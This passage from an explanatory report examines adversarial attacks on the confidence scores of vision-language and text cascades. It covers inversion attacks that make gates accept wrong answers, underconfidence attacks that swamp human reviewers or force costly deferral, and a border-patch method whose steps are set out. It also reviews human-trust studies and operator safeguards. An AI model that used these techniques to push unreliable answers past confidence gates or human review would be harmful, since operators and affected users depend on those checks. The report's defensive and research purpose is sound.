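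According to the paper's main text, the transferred attack also made this gate accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected. In the paper's detailed results, however, the 84.8% is a share of all wrong answers. The gate already accepted 10% of wrong answers before the attack, so the total is up to about 86% on the first reading and 95% on the second.

The table gives accuracy among accepted answers at each model's natural error rate, for four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

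| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, no attack | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, POPE | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA, GQA | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Molmo, POPE | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, VQAv2 | 71.4% | 92.3% | 82.1% | 50.3% |

Under the transferred attack, the gate remained better than no gate in only four of the 12 combinations: Molmo on POPE and all three Gemma combinations. The direct attack made the gate worse than no gate in those four too, so an operator who had tested only the transferred attack would have wrongly approved the gate for them.

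Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. On the balanced test sets, the transferred attack lowered average accuracy among accepted answers from 81.4% to 47.7% at the original threshold. With a threshold loose enough to accept 53% of wrong answers on clean images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 51.3%. This drop was smaller because the looser threshold rejected fewer wrong answers even before the attack.

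The simulated attacker alters every image, but a real one may control only some of the inputs. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker controls a share *s* of the cases, and the model is equally accurate on those and on the rest. The gate then accepts a share 0.9 − 0.6*s* of the correct answers and 0.1 + 0.7*s* of the wrong ones. This is better than having no gate as long as *s* is below about 62%. With *s* at 10%, accuracy among accepted answers falls only from 97.3% to 95.2%. But in the attacker's own cases, accuracy among accepted answers is 60%, and those cases may matter most.

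### More doubt means more work

An underconfidence attack can do harm by adding review work, even if no wrong answers get through. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day and each review takes 15 minutes. If an attack raises the share of cases the gate defers for review from 10% to 60%, daily review time rises from 25 hours to 150.

Four reviewers who each work seven and a half hours a day can review 120 cases a day at 15 minutes per case. During the attack they fall behind by 480 cases every day. To keep up, they would have to spend only three minutes on each case, and they would probably miss errors that they normally catch.

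The attacker can add to reviewers' workload without altering other people's cases. Fifty extra submissions a day, all designed to look uncertain, would increase the number of cases by only 5% but add 12.5 hours of reviewing, a 50% increase.

### Systems that pay for a larger model

In some automated systems, low confidence takes up computing time instead of staff time. A model cascade sends each query to a small, cheap model first and calls a larger one only if the small model's confidence is too low. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants the large model's answers without paying for them. This user tries to lower the small model's confidence on every query while keeping the image clear enough for the large model to answer.

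The attacker has access to the small model's raw outputs, or those of a related model, but doesn't know which confidence score the cascade uses or where its threshold lies. The attack shrinks the image slightly and puts a patterned border, 16 pixels wide, around it. To design the border, Liu and colleagues did the following:

1. Record the small model's answer to each clean training image, along with its probabilities for the next token at every step.
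2. Flatten those probabilities by dividing the logits by 3 or 4.
3. Adjust the border until the model's probabilities on the bordered images match the flattened ones.

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, dividing the logits by 3 changes the probabilities to about 0.68 and 0.32 but keeps their order. Pushing all tokens towards equal probability would also lower confidence, but Liu and colleagues expected it to do more damage to the content the large model needs.

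The attacker designs Liu and colleagues' border once and can then use it on new images, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack needed a new search for every image. The border can replace pixels outright, and the small model's answer doesn't have to stay the same.

The table gives the average confidence of two small models on MMMU, a set of questions about images, before and after the attack.

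| Confidence score | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Average token probability over the response (geometric mean) | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Word overlap between sampled responses | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

All three scores fell, although the attack targeted none of them specifically. The drop in the third matters because that score compares several sampled responses, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues left scores of that kind out of their main tests. The number of queries that reach the large model depends on the threshold, which the operator sets on clean data to defer a chosen share. Liu and colleagues report that adding the border consistently sent more queries to the large model than blurring the image or using a prompt designed to lower the model's confidence.

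An attack can make a cascade more expensive than using the large model alone. Suppose each query costs 1 unit on the small model and 10 units on the large one. If the cascade defers 20% of queries to the large model, the average cost per query is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units. If an attack makes it defer every query, the cost rises to 11 units, because every query runs on both models.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked text cascades by adding a string of words to the prompt. In most of these systems, a separate small language model decides whether to accept an answer or pass the query on. The string targets both this model and the one that answers. In the worst cases, it raised token costs by 148.9% and running time by 108.9%. They also describe attacks that monitoring spending alone would miss, which keep a query with the weak model so that the system returns its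 wrong or unsafe answer.

A router makes a similar choice based on the query, before any model has answered. Liu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that manipulate which model a router selects. Early-exit networks stop computing at an intermediate layer once they are confident enough, so a similar attack that lowers their confidence should make them run longer.

### How people respond to a confidence score

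An automated gate applies its threshold the same way every time, but a person may ignore the score, follow it or learn to distrust it. In the experiments on how people respond, researchers generated or selected the scores. The results therefore show how people respond to misleading scores, but not whether an attacker could produce them.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions, and could keep their own prediction or use the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is right on similar people. Those who did used the model's prediction significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who saw no confidence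 score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The effect held even when participants had to choose without seeing the model's prediction.

But showing the score did not make the final predictions measurably more accurate. The participants were right 65% of the time alone and the model 75%, and both tended to struggle with the same cases, so the participants could not do better when the model was unsure. A false score could still have led them to rely on wrong predictions. The study had only nine participants in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from showing the score.

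Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 1,224 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. They varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy (60% or 90%), and the accuracy participants were told the model had achieved in the first half of the experiment (55% or 95%). Each participant saw only low confidence scores (0.5 to 0.8) or only high ones (0.8 to 1).

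In the first half of the experiment, among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, high confidence raised the average belief that a prediction was correct by 7.2 percentage points. It did not reliably change how often they followed the model, but a higher stated accuracy did. Obadinma and colleagues cite this study and Zhang and colleagues' as evidence that high confidence makes people more likely to rely on a model. Zhang and colleagues' earlier study supports that claim, but the claim overstates what this one found.

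The difference in study design may explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw confidence vary from case to case and could use it to choose between cases, while those in Rechkemmer and Yin's study saw only a narrow range of scores and had little to compare. If so, an attack that raises a few scores would influence people more than one that raises all of them.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) also supports the idea that people use the score to tell cases apart. Showing confidence levels led people to rely on the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The score can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement, which in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure, and the screen shows 90%. If the doctor's confidence rises to 80%, it is further from their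 actual accuracy, and they see less reason to ask for a second opinion.

### A few false scores can do lasting damage

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how people behave after seeing misleading confidence scores. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions were fictional, so participants could judge the answers only by the displayed confidence. After each bet, they learned whether the system had been right.

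One group saw only answers with reasonable confidence scores. Two other groups saw ten answers with reasonable scores, then five with misleading scores, then another 45 with reasonable scores. The misleading scores were either 70% to 100% for wrong answers or 10% to 40% for right answers.

The scores became informative again after the five confidently wrong answers, but participants bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. They earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. Participants who instead saw five correct answers with low confidence earned slightly more, at 4.2 cents per question. In another experiment, average earnings fell from 5.3 cents per question with no confidently wrong answers to 4.8 after one and 2.9 after nine.

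An attacker might therefore need only a short burst of false scores to make people stop using a good system. Even after the original scores were restored, people wouldn't immediately trust them again.

Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people can adapt if they get feedback. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's guess about which colour had more dots, and judged whether the guess was right. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the displayed confidence could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the result after each of 50 rounds. The table gives their accuracy in the first and last ten rounds.

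| Confidence scores | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those with standard scores. Reversed scores, which resemble the result of an inversion attack, were much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% never learned the pattern, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or lower. Fewer than 15% failed to learn in the other groups. A participant who used the reversed scores perfectly would have been right about 97% of the time.

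Real users would probably do worse, because many never find out whether a prediction was right, or find out only months later. An attacker can also change the pattern. People who had learned to invert the scores would make the wrong choices as soon as the attack stopped.

Experiments and reported incidents in which an attacker changes the confidence score people see are hard to find. *When AI Persuades* (2026) comes close, but it manipulates explanations rather than scores. Participants rate their trust after seeing either a correct answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation built from the same template. A direct test would attack a real model's score without changing its prediction, and compare people's decisions with and without the attack.

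### What an operator can do

Few studies test operating safeguards against attacks on the score, so an operator has to work mostly from the results of the attacks themselves.

The operator should list everyone who could attack the score, including anyone who can supply inputs, query the system, download the model, or change the data that set the threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' white-box attack, for example, is a much smaller threat to a hospital that runs a private model on images from its own scanners than to a public service built on a downloadable model. For each attacker, the operator can test the gate and calculate *a* and *b*. If the accepted answers are still accurate enough under the strongest of these attacks, the gate can operate without human review. If they aren't, a person should check every case that this attacker can influence, whatever its score.

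**Reviewers should check a random sample of accepted cases.** The sample must not depend on the score, because an attacker may control the score. Reviewers should also judge each case before they see its score, so that it doesn't influence them. In the earlier example, the gate accepts 740 of 1,000 answers, and 2.7% of those are wrong. Suppose reviewers check 30 accepted answers a day, which takes seven and a half hours, and raise an alarm if they find five or more errors. They would raise a false alarm on about one day in 850. If the attack pushed the error rate among accepted answers to 40%, they would almost certainly notice on the first day.

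An attacker who controls only 10% of cases is harder to catch, because the error rate rises only to 4.8% and the alarm would go off on about one day in 75. Adding up the results over 20 days helps, because reviewers would find about 29 errors on average, compared with 16 without an attack.

The random sample also gives a simple test of the gate. If accepted answers are less accurate than deferred ones, *b* is greater than *a* and the gate is worse than no gate. In the example, accepted answers are 97.3% accurate and deferred answers 30.8% accurate before the attack. After it, accepted answers are 60% accurate and deferred answers 93.3%. Reviewers already check the deferred cases, so the only extra work is checking the sample of accepted ones. The test only works if reviewers can tell which answers are right, which a lender's staff can't do for a new loan.

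**An operator can cap deferrals by source.** A limit on how many reviews one customer can trigger stops a single account from filling the queue. In a cascade, the operator can limit how often each user gets the large model and use the small model's answer after that. An attacker with many accounts could get around either limit, and both limits would hurt honest users with many difficult cases.

A cap on total deferrals is riskier. If the system automatically accepts every case once the cap is reached, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless cases and then get a bad one accepted without review. Cases that arrive after the cap is reached should wait, or go to a simpler procedure that doesn't use the score.

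**Operators should plan a fallback for when the scores shift.** They can track average confidence and the share of cases deferred, both overall and for each source, and decide in advance how large a change should suspend automatic acceptance. The system should not adjust its own threshold to restore the usual share of deferrals. If an attack has inverted the scores, so that wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones, that adjustment would bring deferrals back to normal while the system kept accepting wrong answers.

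Staff must also have enough time to carry out the fallback. In the simulated breast screening programme, the software decided 38% of exams alone, so returning to two radiologists for every exam would increase the radiologists' reading by about 61%. A service with 1,000 cases a day and 30 hours of reviewing time couldn't review every case, because that would take 250 hours, so it would have to decide beforehand which cases can wait. An attacker may also trigger the fallback, so the operator should choose one that staff can keep up for as long as an investigation takes.
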